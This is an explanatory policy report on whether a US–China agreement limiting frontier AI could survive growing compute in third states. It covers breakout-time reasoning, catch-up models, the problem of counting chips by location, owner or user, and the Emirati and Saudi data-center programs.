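# Countries with growing AI compute outside a US–China agreement

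## What a US–China limit on AI would measure, and whom it would leave out

The United States and China make the world's most capable AI systems and together have most of the computing power that such systems run on. Proposals to slow or cap AI development by treaty therefore usually begin with these two countries. Under such a treaty, each country would promise to keep AI below some level and would have some way to check on the other. No such agreement exists as of December 2026.

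Gulf states, India and several European governments are backing large data centers, and a treaty between the United States and China would not bind any of them. International law calls the countries bound by a treaty its parties and a country outside it a third state. Whether a US–China limit could last as computing power grows in third states depends first on what the limit would measure.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

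The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but not about limits on it. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. In September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The two official wordings, which appear side by side in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. However, the Trump administration now calls the technology "super intelligence", and the White House promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese State Council said "in" November.

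Neither text caps chips, training runs or model abilities. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the incident channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

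Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says Chinese negotiators ran short of time in September and left the specifics for November. It also sketches an agenda. The two sides could agree on what counts as a major risk, settle which incidents a government must report, how fast, and what happens if it fails to report them, and let more countries be heard. The last item is the closest the talks have come to addressing third countries, and it concerns their participation in the discussion rather than their chips.

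It is unclear whether the November round took place. In early October, China's foreign ministry would not give a date, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (24 November 2026) still described the round as set for that month and did not describe a meeting.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI risks and to keep AI under human control at all times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails",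 but that he and Xi had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology. The meeting produced a principle about military decisions and a phrase about guardrails, but no number that anyone could check. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

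### Modest talks, or a slower frontier

There is a reasonable case for keeping the talks this small. Former US officials told Chow that such talks give Washington a view of China's advances, risks and weak points that it would not otherwise have. A government can also swap testing methods or answer a hotline without giving up chips or admitting inspectors. In a speech before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described the aim as preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems" (Lawder and Freifeld, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). He has also argued that the American lead is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, a view consistent with supporting a hotline while opposing a cap.

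A hotline works only after something has gone wrong, so Caixin's commentator argues that the next round of talks should take up what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Advocates of a pause go much further. They want both countries to hold back the frontier, meaning the most capable AI that exists, mainly because they think each generation of models helps researchers build the next one faster. If they are right, the number of months between a tolerable system and a dangerous one is shrinking while diplomats are still deciding what counts as a major risk.

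The argument from acceleration is serious, and the modest program does not address it. But neither government has shown any interest in a cap, and Lawder and Freifeld report that Trump was reluctant in September to add any guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The choice between a cap and the modest program also matters for third states. If India doubled its data centers, a hotline between Washington and Beijing would work just as well, but a cap would work less well because of how it would be calculated.

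### Breakout time, detection time and the response window

Negotiators could cap the number of chips a country may run, the size of a training run, or the capability of the finished model. A government most wants to know how long it would have if the other side cheated, which none of these figures measures. Breakout time, the time a state starting now would need to reach a capability the agreement forbids, measures this directly.

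Suppose a government secretly begins work on a forbidden system that takes twelve months to finish, and the other party notices after four months. The breakout time is twelve months and the detection time is four. The remaining eight months are the response window, in which the other party can act before it loses its position. It might protest, cut off chip supplies, restart its own program or, in the extreme case, attack the data centers. If the only response that would work is restarting its own program, and this takes ten months, the agreement has failed to protect that party, even though a breakout time of a year seemed long enough.

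In symbols, let *B* be the breakout time, *D* the detection time and *R* the time that an effective response takes. The response window is *B* − *D*, and a party is safe only if

*B* − *D* ≥ *R*.

The safety margin is whatever is left over. Negotiators can widen it by lengthening *B*, which means fewer chips or weaker permitted models, or by shortening *D*, which means more intrusive inspection. They can also shorten *R* by letting each party keep staff and chips ready. But the chips, power, models and staff that let a country respond quickly would also let it cheat quickly, so a shorter *R* for one party tends to mean a shorter *B* as the other party sees it.

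### The Iran deal as a model

The idea of breakout time comes from nuclear diplomacy. The standard example is the 2015 agreement between Iran, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and Germany, where it meant the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, American officials estimated it at two to three months. The negotiators wanted at least a year and set the deal's limits to achieve that.

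Making one bomb's worth of weapons-grade material from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 "separative work units", the standard measure of enrichment effort. One of Iran's first-generation centrifuges does a little under one unit a year. The deal left Iran about 5,000 such machines for enrichment, so a dash for a bomb would take about a year. A large stock of partly enriched uranium would have shortened that time, so the deal also capped that stock at 300 kilograms. International inspectors had daily access to the enrichment plants and could expect to notice a dash within days or weeks, which left most of the year to respond.

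The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. The deal's end therefore reflects politics more than a flaw in the method. But the case was an easy one, because the negotiators were measuring a single country and the other governments at the table were not competing with it to build a first bomb.

A proposal from September 2026, written with the Washington summit in mind, would apply the same method to AI. A pause would hold models and chips at a level from which a skilled and well-funded team would still need two to three years to build gravely dangerous AI, defined as AI that can carry out AI research entirely by itself or help someone make and release a deadly virus. The target is long because this time is hard to estimate. Uranium enrichment proceeds at a steady rate, but AI progress speeds up further progress,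 so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system should take less time than the fifth before it. The author prefers a three-year target because, if the estimate proved three times too long, there would still be a year left, compared with four months under a one-year target.

Fewer chips can offset a stronger model in this calculation. A pause that permits a stronger model but half as many chips might give the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model and the full number. The author thought that AI able to do its own research was only one to two years off at the current pace. On that estimate, the breakout time was already below the target and a freeze at the existing level would come too late, so the author proposed destroying the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of some of the strongest systems. This can set anyone back only so far, because anyone can download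 and keep an open-weight model, and the author put the best of these only six to eight months behind the leaders.

Nobody can yet calculate an AI breakout time the way engineers calculate one for uranium enrichment, because AI research effort has no accepted unit comparable to the separative work unit. The proposal's "two to three years" is a judgment with a large allowance for error, which is a real weakness. A plain chip cap rests on the same judgment, but there it is unstated.

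### A calculation with two countries in it

Negotiators of a US–China agreement would base the caps on the chips and models the two countries have, and the inspections on how quickly each could detect a violation by the other. They would calculate the safety margin from those figures, without accounting for any other country.

The table shows what can go wrong. The numbers are invented, and all of them are months.

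| | Breakout time | Detection time | Response window | Time an effective response takes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A party that cheats | 24 | 3 | 21 | 12 | 9 |
| A third state at the same starting point | 24 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| The same third state after more building | 18 | 12 | 6 | 12 | −6 |

In the second row, the third state is no closer to a dangerous system than the parties are, but the margin still disappears because inspectors have no right to enter its data centers and the parties must rely on satellites, sales records and spies. In the third row, the third state has kept buying chips, which it is free to do, and the window is half as long as the parties need.

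Responding to a third state would also be harder. When a party cheats, the other can cite the breach and consider itself released, but a third state has not breached the agreement, so its actions would release neither party. Before either could lawfully restart its own program, both would have to agree that the outsider was a threat, and each might suspect the outsider of working for the other. The response could easily take more than twelve months.

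### How much compute lies outside the two countries

How soon any of this would matter depends partly on how much compute countries outside the agreement have. Compute here means AI chips in working data centers, and analysts often count it in equivalents of one Nvidia H100 chip so that they can add up different models. By the usual figures, the United States has about 75 percent of the world total, China about 15 percent, the European Union about 5 percent, and everyone else about 5 percent. These figures date from 2025 and come largely from the research group Epoch AI, whose list of large computing clusters covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips. Countries have built a lot since then, so the figures are a rough starting point.

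A US–China agreement would cover nine tenths of the world's compute, and the remaining tenth belongs to many countries that have no plan to pool it. But if the parties froze their compute and everyone else doubled theirs each year, the outside share would grow from 10 percent to about 31 percent in two years. If the parties allowed themselves only a tenth of their present compute for frontier work, the rest of the world would already have slightly more compute than the two could use for that work together. Breakout time depends on how many chips one determined country can use, regardless of its share of the world total.

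Figures by country also assign chips to the country where they are located, which can overstate or understate the computing power available to that country. A data center in the Gulf adds to its host's total even if an American company decides what runs there and can shut it off. China's total, in turn, omits the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips in overseas data centers that Chinese entities can rent, AsiaOne reported. A week later, according to Caixin, Washington blacklisted several Southeast Asian companies, one of them with links to Alibaba. A treaty that covered only chips on American and Chinese soil would miss this overseas capacity. To count everything the parties control or rent, inspectors would have to enter data centers in countries outside the treaty.

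## How fast a third state could reach the frontier

The most direct way a third state can weaken a US–China limit is by using its chips to build frontier AI. Its developers keep working after the parties stop, and in time they reach the level at which the parties stopped. Even a state that never tries this can weaken the limit. It can rent chips to a party or let chips pass through its ports, which gives that party computing power that no inspector has counted. Its building program can also frighten a party into leaving the agreement. A government that expects an outsider to pass it in two years has a reason to quit now, while it still leads, even if its forecast is wrong.

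These dangers need different remedies, because a ban on renting computing power abroad would not slow a third state's own program, nor would inspecting rented chips reassure a government that fears that program.

The evidence is best for lending, because it already happens. In spring 2026 Epoch AI noted that US export rules generally allowed Chinese customers to use cloud computing outside China, though Washington tightened those rules in November. Chips also reach China through third states. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz considers this gap consistent with smuggling in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through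 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, which would be near or above the top of that range, depending on the chips.

### Location, ownership and operating control

A data center can be in one country while its owner and operator are from others. Suppose an American cloud company fills a building in a third state with its own chips and rents them to a Chinese developer. The chips would be counted under the host country if sorted by location, the United States if sorted by owner, and China if sorted by user. The American company would have most of the operating control, which is the power to decide what the data center runs and to stop it.

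Published counts of AI compute differ considerably. Epoch AI's customs data show that 72 percent of the compute added since 2022 is located in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which leaves about 18 percent for everyone else, nearly twice the one-tenth share suggested by the older figures. Measured by ownership, Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that China's share rises to about 18 percent when measured by number of chips, because many of its chips are weak. The same article puts the American share of new compute at 78 percent in the first half of 2026, so third states are not currently gaining on the United States, though they would begin to if the parties to the agreement stopped building.

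Operating control is the hardest to measure. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of the total value, and 56 percent of the value of projects meant for AI. Operators from the host country accounted for 11 percent of the total value, and the researchers could not identify an operator for another 36 percent. These shares are rough because the data end in 2024 and the paper uses project value as a proxy for computing power. They matter for an agreement because a government can give legal orders to its own companies abroad. The US government could order an American operator to refuse a prohibited training run in a country outside the agreement. However, the host government also has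 jurisdiction over the data center, and the law alone may not settle whose order prevails.

An estimate of how fast a third state's own program could reach the frontier should count the chips under that state's operating control. Assessing whether the state lends compute to others requires a count by user, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats who uses chips as a separate question from who owns them. A frightened government might react to the data centers it can see without waiting for either count.

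### From gigawatts to chips

When governments and companies announce data centers, they usually give the size in gigawatts of electric power. Epoch AI lists both power and compute for the largest sites, so its figures can be used to convert one to the other. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 megawatts of IT power (power for the computing equipment alone) and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1,246 megawatts and about 1.48 million H100-equivalents. Both have **about 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of IT power**.

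Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 percent to a site's power needs, so an announced gigawatt supports only 0.8 to 1 million H100-equivalents if it refers to the whole site. The number also depends on the type of chip. Amazon's large site in Indiana, which uses the company's own chips, gets about 0.8 million from a gigawatt of IT power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines an H100-equivalent by a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, the number format that most frontier training runs use, so it measures how much computing a site could do rather than how much it does.

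Epoch AI estimates that the 99 sites it tracks have 46 percent of the world's AI compute. Those sites have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, so at 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, the world total would be about 40 million. If the United States has three quarters of that, or about 30 million, a third state with one gigawatt has about 4 percent as much compute as the United States. Given the uncertainty in Epoch AI's coverage, the figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 7 percent.

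### Gan's model of two countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long a country that has stopped could stay ahead of one that has not, if the follower starts six months behind. Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and his model is the most detailed treatment of the problem so far.

The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Let *G* be the gap between the two countries' capabilities, *a* the progress per month from the follower's own research, and *δ* the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower then advances by *a* + *δG* a month. If the leader halts and *a* stays constant, the follower catches up after

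*T* = (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*/*a*).

As the gap shrinks, the follower has less left to learn from the leader and must close the rest through its own research. Catching up therefore takes longer than the lag suggests. In Gan's main example, the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. Gan took the six and 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the diffusion rate to fit them, so none of these figures are measurements.

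Under the modeled agreement, both countries stop improving their AI models but keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months. The pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so research capacity (the pace a country's chips can sustain with a given quality of model) doubles every year. The visible gap between the two countries' models stays the same during the pause, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to close it with. A follower that starts on the first day needs 12 months to close the gap, one that starts at month 12 needs 8.61 months, and one that starts at month 24 needs 5.74.

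Gan then asks how short this time can become before the agreement fails. He assigns each government a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other side does not respond in time. A cheater caught in time falls back into a race and gets 1.0. Cheating is therefore unattractive only if the chance of escaping detection is at most 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent. If inspectors would discover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, a cheater escapes for *w* months with probability *e*^(−*mw*), so deterrence requires

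*mw* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

Inspection places a burden of 27*m* on each government, in the same units, and neither will accept a burden greater than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. The discovery rate can therefore be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 a month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical window of **6.89 months**. The follower's catch-up time falls below this at month 18.9. From then on, the burden of enough inspection to deter cheating exceeds each government's gain from the agreement.

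The date until which the agreement can last depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of inspection moves it from month 18.9 to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart its program, the date falls to month 10.9. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, which is too fast for an agreement at the baseline cost. Gan calls the payoffs illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values behind them. When he replaces his assumed risks with those of the scenario itself, the agreement is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The 18.9-month figure is therefore not a forecast. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it follows from growing compute and appears in every variant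 that has a window.

Gan's model has no third country, but his payoffs can show how fear of even a small gain by one might end an agreement. Gan sets the payoff for keeping the pause at 2.5, assuming that each party ends up with half of the control over what follows. If both parties expect a third state to gain ground during the pause, leaving each of them with 45 percent, and the payoffs from racing and cheating stay the same, then keeping the pause is worth 2.32. The gain from the agreement falls to 1.32, the critical window rises to about 10.4 months, and the agreement fails around month 5. If each party expects only 40 percent, the critical window is longer than the 12 months available at the start, and there is no agreement. This extension is not Gan's, and it uses his invented payoffs.

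### Applying the formula to a third state

Gan also gives a formula for a follower that learns nothing from the leader. The calculation below applies it to a third state, which Gan does not do.

Take the leader's research capacity on the day of the pause as 1, and let it have grown at a rate *g* of ln 2/12 a month, which doubles it every year. The third state is *L* months behind, so it must repeat the research that the leader did in its last *L* months. Adding up the leader's capacity over those months gives

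(1 − *e*^(−*gL*))/*g*.

The third state has *k* times the leader's research capacity. Because of the square root, a state with 4 percent of the leader's compute has a *k* of 0.2. If its capacity also doubles every year, the research it does in the first *T* months of the pause comes to

*k*(*e*^(*gT*) − 1)/*g*.

It reaches the frontier when the two amounts are equal. The *g* in the denominators cancels, which leaves *k*(*e*^(*gT*) − 1) = 1 − *e*^(−*gL*), and solving for *T* gives

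***T* = (1/*g*) ln[1 + (1 − *e*^(−*gL*))/*k*].**

For a lag of 12 months, *e*^(−*gL*) is one half. A state with 4 percent of the leader's compute then needs (1/*g*) ln(1 + 0.5/0.2), or about 22 months.

Some third states are building compute faster than the leader. If the state's research capacity grows at its own rate *h*, the same steps give *T* = (1/*h*) ln[1 + (*h*/*g*)(1 − *e*^(−*gL*))/*k*]. If its compute doubles every three months, *h* is twice *g*, and *T* falls from 22 months to (1/*h*) ln 6, or about 15.5 months.

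The table gives catch-up times in months. The power figures use the conversion above and treat the entire United States as the leader.

| Compute relative to the leader's | IT power, late 2026 | 12-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag, compute doubles every 3 months | 12-month lag, no new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 GW | 31.0 | 23.7 | 20.8 | 86.6 |
| 4% | 1 GW | 21.7 | 15.6 | 15.5 | 43.3 |
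| 25% | 6 GW | 12.0 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 17.3 |

A third state has made no commitments under the agreement, so it can start catching up on the first day of the pause, and inspections do not slow it. The pause in the AI Futures Project's scenario lasts five years, and most of the catch-up times in the table are under two and a half years.

The parties could at least monitor a third state's data centers by satellite. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from satellite pictures of its cooling equipment, and about 80 percent of those estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of that size would change the 22-month figure only to about 20 or 24 months. However, satellites cannot show what the chips are doing, and the customer of a large data center is often secret.

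Operating control affects *k* in the formula. If a state hosts 4 percent of the leader's compute but foreign companies control three quarters of those chips, it can count on only 1 percent for a program that those companies oppose. Its catch-up time then rises from 22 months to 31.

### What would shorten these times

The formula leaves out diffusion, so it treats the third state as more isolated than it would be. The state could shorten its lag *L* immediately by starting from an open-weight model. The best of these are six to eight months behind the leaders, according to the estimate in the September 2026 pause proposal. If it started from one of them, a state with 4 percent of the leader's compute would need 16 to 18 months, instead of the 22 that follow from a 12-month lag. It might need longer, because a downloaded model does not come with the training data or with engineers who know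 how to build its successor. If the agreement also stops the companies that release the best open models, later releases will not shorten the lag much further.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, could continue throughout the pause. The parties' companies would presumably still sell access to their existing models, and developers in a third state could buy it and collect the answers. Gan's main example suggests how much such diffusion could help a follower whose own research is only as strong as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. The follower makes up its six-month lag in 12 months with diffusion, compared with about 20 months by the formula without it.

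Slowing the spread of knowledge may delay a follower more than slowing its supply of chips. In Gan's simulations, halving the diffusion rate raises the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of its research capacity raises it only to 13.3. The simulations leave out the costs of both measures, such as the paying customers a company loses when it restricts access to its models.

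### What would lengthen them

The short times for small states assume very fast growth. To reach the frontier in 31 months, the state with 1 percent of the leader's compute must expand its compute about 36-fold, from roughly a quarter of a gigawatt to 9 gigawatts with today's chips. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, that would cost about $340 billion. Better chips would reduce the power needed, but few governments could obtain the money, electricity and hardware in that time.

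Some of these countries would not have enough electricity to reach the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts would take up about half of France's generating capacity and 90 percent of Britain's, though either country could power a few gigawatt-scale sites. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of announced gigawatt-scale projects across six countries outside the United States, China and Europe. None of the six has announced more than about 5 gigawatts, and large projects are often delayed or scaled back.

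The doubling time in the formula is also slightly too short. World AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), but the amount sold each quarter has doubled only about every nine months since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). With a seven-month doubling time for both countries, the state with 4 percent needs about 24 months, and with nine months it needs about 27. If it could buy no more chips, it would need 43 months. For a small state, the column without new chips is the best guide if the parties control the chip supply and are willing to restrict it.

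On the other hand, treating the whole United States as the leader may make third states look too small. American companies compete with one another, and no single developer has the country's 30 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025, or about 1.3 million each on average. If their compute has grown about as fast as the world total, each now has a little over 4 million. A government that put one gigawatt into a single program would have more than a quarter as much compute as one of these companies, and would catch up in about 12 months instead of 22. It would also need researchers as good as theirs, which the formula assumes it has.

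### After the frontier

A third state that reaches the level where the parties stopped does not necessarily gain a lasting lead. After that it has nobody to copy, while the parties can restart with far more chips. In Gan's example, the pause lasts 36 months and the end point is AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which is 18 months of progress beyond the paused level at the leader's full speed. Even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing until the pause ends, the leader reaches that point first, in month 39.6. It needs less than four months after the pause because its compute has kept growing.

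The formula also applies to this end point. A state that begins 12 months behind with 4 percent of the leader's compute passes the frozen frontier in month 22 but reaches the end point only in month 44, after the leader. With 25 percent of the leader's compute, it reaches it in month 30, while the parties are still waiting. The state with 4 percent would reach it in month 28 if its compute doubled every three months.

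The leader's fast finish depends on the chips it added during the pause. If the agreement froze chips as well as models, as some proposals would, the leader would need the full 18 months after restarting and would finish in month 54, ten months after the state that began with 4 percent of the leader's compute.

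## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building a one-gigawatt AI cluster in Abu Dhabi, and Saudi Arabia wants more than six gigawatts by 2034. Both countries buy mostly American chips, need US government permission for many of the purchases, and expect American companies to use much of what they build. The threat these data centers would pose to an agreement depends on both their size and who decides what they run.

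### From announcement to working chips

Both countries have announced far more capacity than they have running.

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW campus, including the 1 GW Stargate UAE cluster (May 2025) | 1.9 GW by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034 (plan as of September 2026) |
| Licensed for chip export | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for G42 (November 2025); no license needed for the government, eight US companies and, until April 6, 2027, G42 and Core42 (July 2026) | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips for Humain (November 2025); further shipments need new licenses |
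| Built | Two Stargate buildings, partly finished in the latest satellite image (November 2025) | 467 MW of data centers of all kinds (first quarter of 2026) |
| Powered on | Nothing confirmed at Stargate UAE; first 200 MW due in December 2026 | AMD systems (September 2026) and a small Nvidia cluster |

The UAE and the United States unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus during President Trump's visit in May 2025. The campus would cover ten square miles and draw on nuclear, solar and gas power, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The builder is G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The first phase would probably have 100,000 Nvidia chips,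 according to Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025).

It is unclear whether any of the Abu Dhabi campus is running. *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), a vendor's press release of 17 November on IT Business Net, still described the first 200 megawatts as "supposed to be live this year". Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated six days later, puts the site's current power at zero and projects that the first two buildings will open in December. Epoch AI based that date partly on a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, which is more than a year late and also due in December. Its latest picture of the Abu Dhabi site is a year old, so both the zero and the December date are estimates.

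Saudi Arabia's program belongs mostly to Humain, which the kingdom's Public Investment Fund set up in May 2025. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, reports Humain's targets for 2030 and 2034 and the official figure of 467 megawatts for all Saudi data centers, up from 68 in 2021. That figure includes ordinary data centers, so it is a poor measure of AI chip capacity. AMD chips are serving customers, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia through HUMAIN* (2026). So is an Nvidia cluster, which Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* describes as a small part of a much larger commitment.

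Humain has many projects planned. In October it agreed to add up to 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems, or about 27,000 chips by the company's estimate in EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported that the company was still seeking a builder for a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh that month. A joint venture with AMD and Cisco is to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027 and reach a gigawatt by 2030. Elon Musk's xAI plans a site of more than 500 megawatts, and Amazon's cloud division is to install up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh, according to the Saudi Gazette. Some of these plans probably overlap, so their sum would overstate the total.

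### Who can stop a training run

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a new US rule published in the Federal Register, lets exporters send advanced AI chips to the UAE without a license only if the recipient and every end user have approval. Emirati government agencies have approval, as do eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and Core42 are the only Emirati companies with approval. Press reports in July 2026 described the rule as freeing the UAE from chip licenses, but it frees only certain buyers, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*.

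Approval for those two companies ends on April 6, 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to the Commerce Department to keep it. Hancock reports that G42's executives have held early talks about selling a majority stake to US companies, and analysts link the talks to G42's need for chips after that date. The rule also covers transfers inside the country, so G42 needs an American license to pass its chips to an unapproved Emirati company.

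The approval for government agencies to buy chips is a bigger problem for an AI agreement. It has no end date, and the rule doesn't limit how many chips they may buy. It excludes state-owned companies and the agencies' contractors. But if a ministry filled a data center with its own chips and ran it with its own staff, no American company could refuse a training run there. The US government could withdraw the approval, which would stop later shipments but leave the delivered chips in place.

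Saudi Arabia has less freedom than the UAE to import advanced chips. The law firm King & Spalding listed it in 2025 among the countries to which exports of these chips need a license, and by September 2026 it still lacked the UAE's improved status. American companies also need licenses to install them in Riyadh. In November 2025 the US government allowed Humain and G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). Both had to accept security and reporting conditions, and the Commerce Department's export bureau monitors compliance, as Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* reported. Humain and Nvidia planned to deploy up to 600,000 chips over three years, some of them in the United States, so Humain's license covered about 6 percent of the plan.

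Day-to-day control depends on contracts as well as export rules. In 2025, the Commerce Department announced that the Abu Dhabi campus's computing power would be reserved for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers, without giving a percentage for either, and promised stricter checks on customers. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user of Stargate UAE and G42 as the likely owner of its chips. In Riyadh, Amazon is to install and manage the chips in its zone. An unnamed American customer is to get 50 of Humain's extra 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

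The US government therefore has two ways to stop a Gulf program. It can block further chip exports, and it can give orders to the American companies that run or rent the sites. The July rule does not give it a way to disable delivered chips remotely. If Washington ordered OpenAI to end its work at Stargate UAE, G42 would still have the idle chips, which it probably owns. G42's staff might be able to use them for other work without Oracle, Nvidia and the other partners, depending on contracts and access arrangements that are not public.

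The United States would have much to lose by using these powers. The Federal Register notice puts Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) records a renewed promise by the UAE to match its AI projects at home with investment in American ones. The UAE also hosts US troops. A president might hesitate to give up these benefits over a training run that the Emirati government described as harmless.

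### Chinese customers, suppliers and models

American officials used to worry mainly that American technology would reach China through the Gulf. In October 2023 they began requiring licenses for chip exports to parts of the Middle East. ThePrint reported in 2024 that G42, which had long-standing Chinese ties, was a focus of their concern. Under a 2025 deal, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology.

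Saudi Arabia has kept more of its Chinese connections. It has defense technology agreements with China, and its oil company Aramco has spoken openly about using models from China's DeepSeek, as Fortune (2025) reported in the week of the GB300 approvals. Using Chinese models gives Saudi engineers practice with open-weight models, which would be the natural starting point for a program without American help, though it does not give China computing power.

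Renting chips to Chinese companies has become harder everywhere. The US rule of November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license for chips going to any overseas data center that will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get a license, or they risk losing access to future exports. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops. Washington may also punish governments that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions or a worse export status. The UAE could therefore lose the good status it now has.

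China could weaken this pressure by supplying chips. If the United States cut off Humain and Chinese companies supplied it instead, Saudi Arabia would get somewhat worse chips and perhaps lose a year. But under a US–China agreement, China would also have reason to refuse, since a Saudi program could overtake China as easily as it could overtake the United States. China also has few chips to spare.

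### Three counts of the same chips

Epoch AI expects the finished Stargate UAE cluster to have about 2.02 million H100-equivalents in early 2028. Negotiators could count this compute under any of three categories.

Counting the UAE cluster toward the US total is reasonable if compute is counted by who uses it. OpenAI would run its models there, and the US government could order the company to stop. The cluster would add about 7 percent to the roughly 30 million H100-equivalents in the United States today. But the Emirati government would then have to admit inspectors to its largest data center under a limit it had never agreed to.

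If compute is counted by location, these chips count as Emirati. Counting by owner gives the same result if the owner is Emirati, as is likely, but ownership could change without the chips moving. If G42 sold a majority stake to an American company, two million H100-equivalents would then count as American, even though the same people would still be running the same machines.

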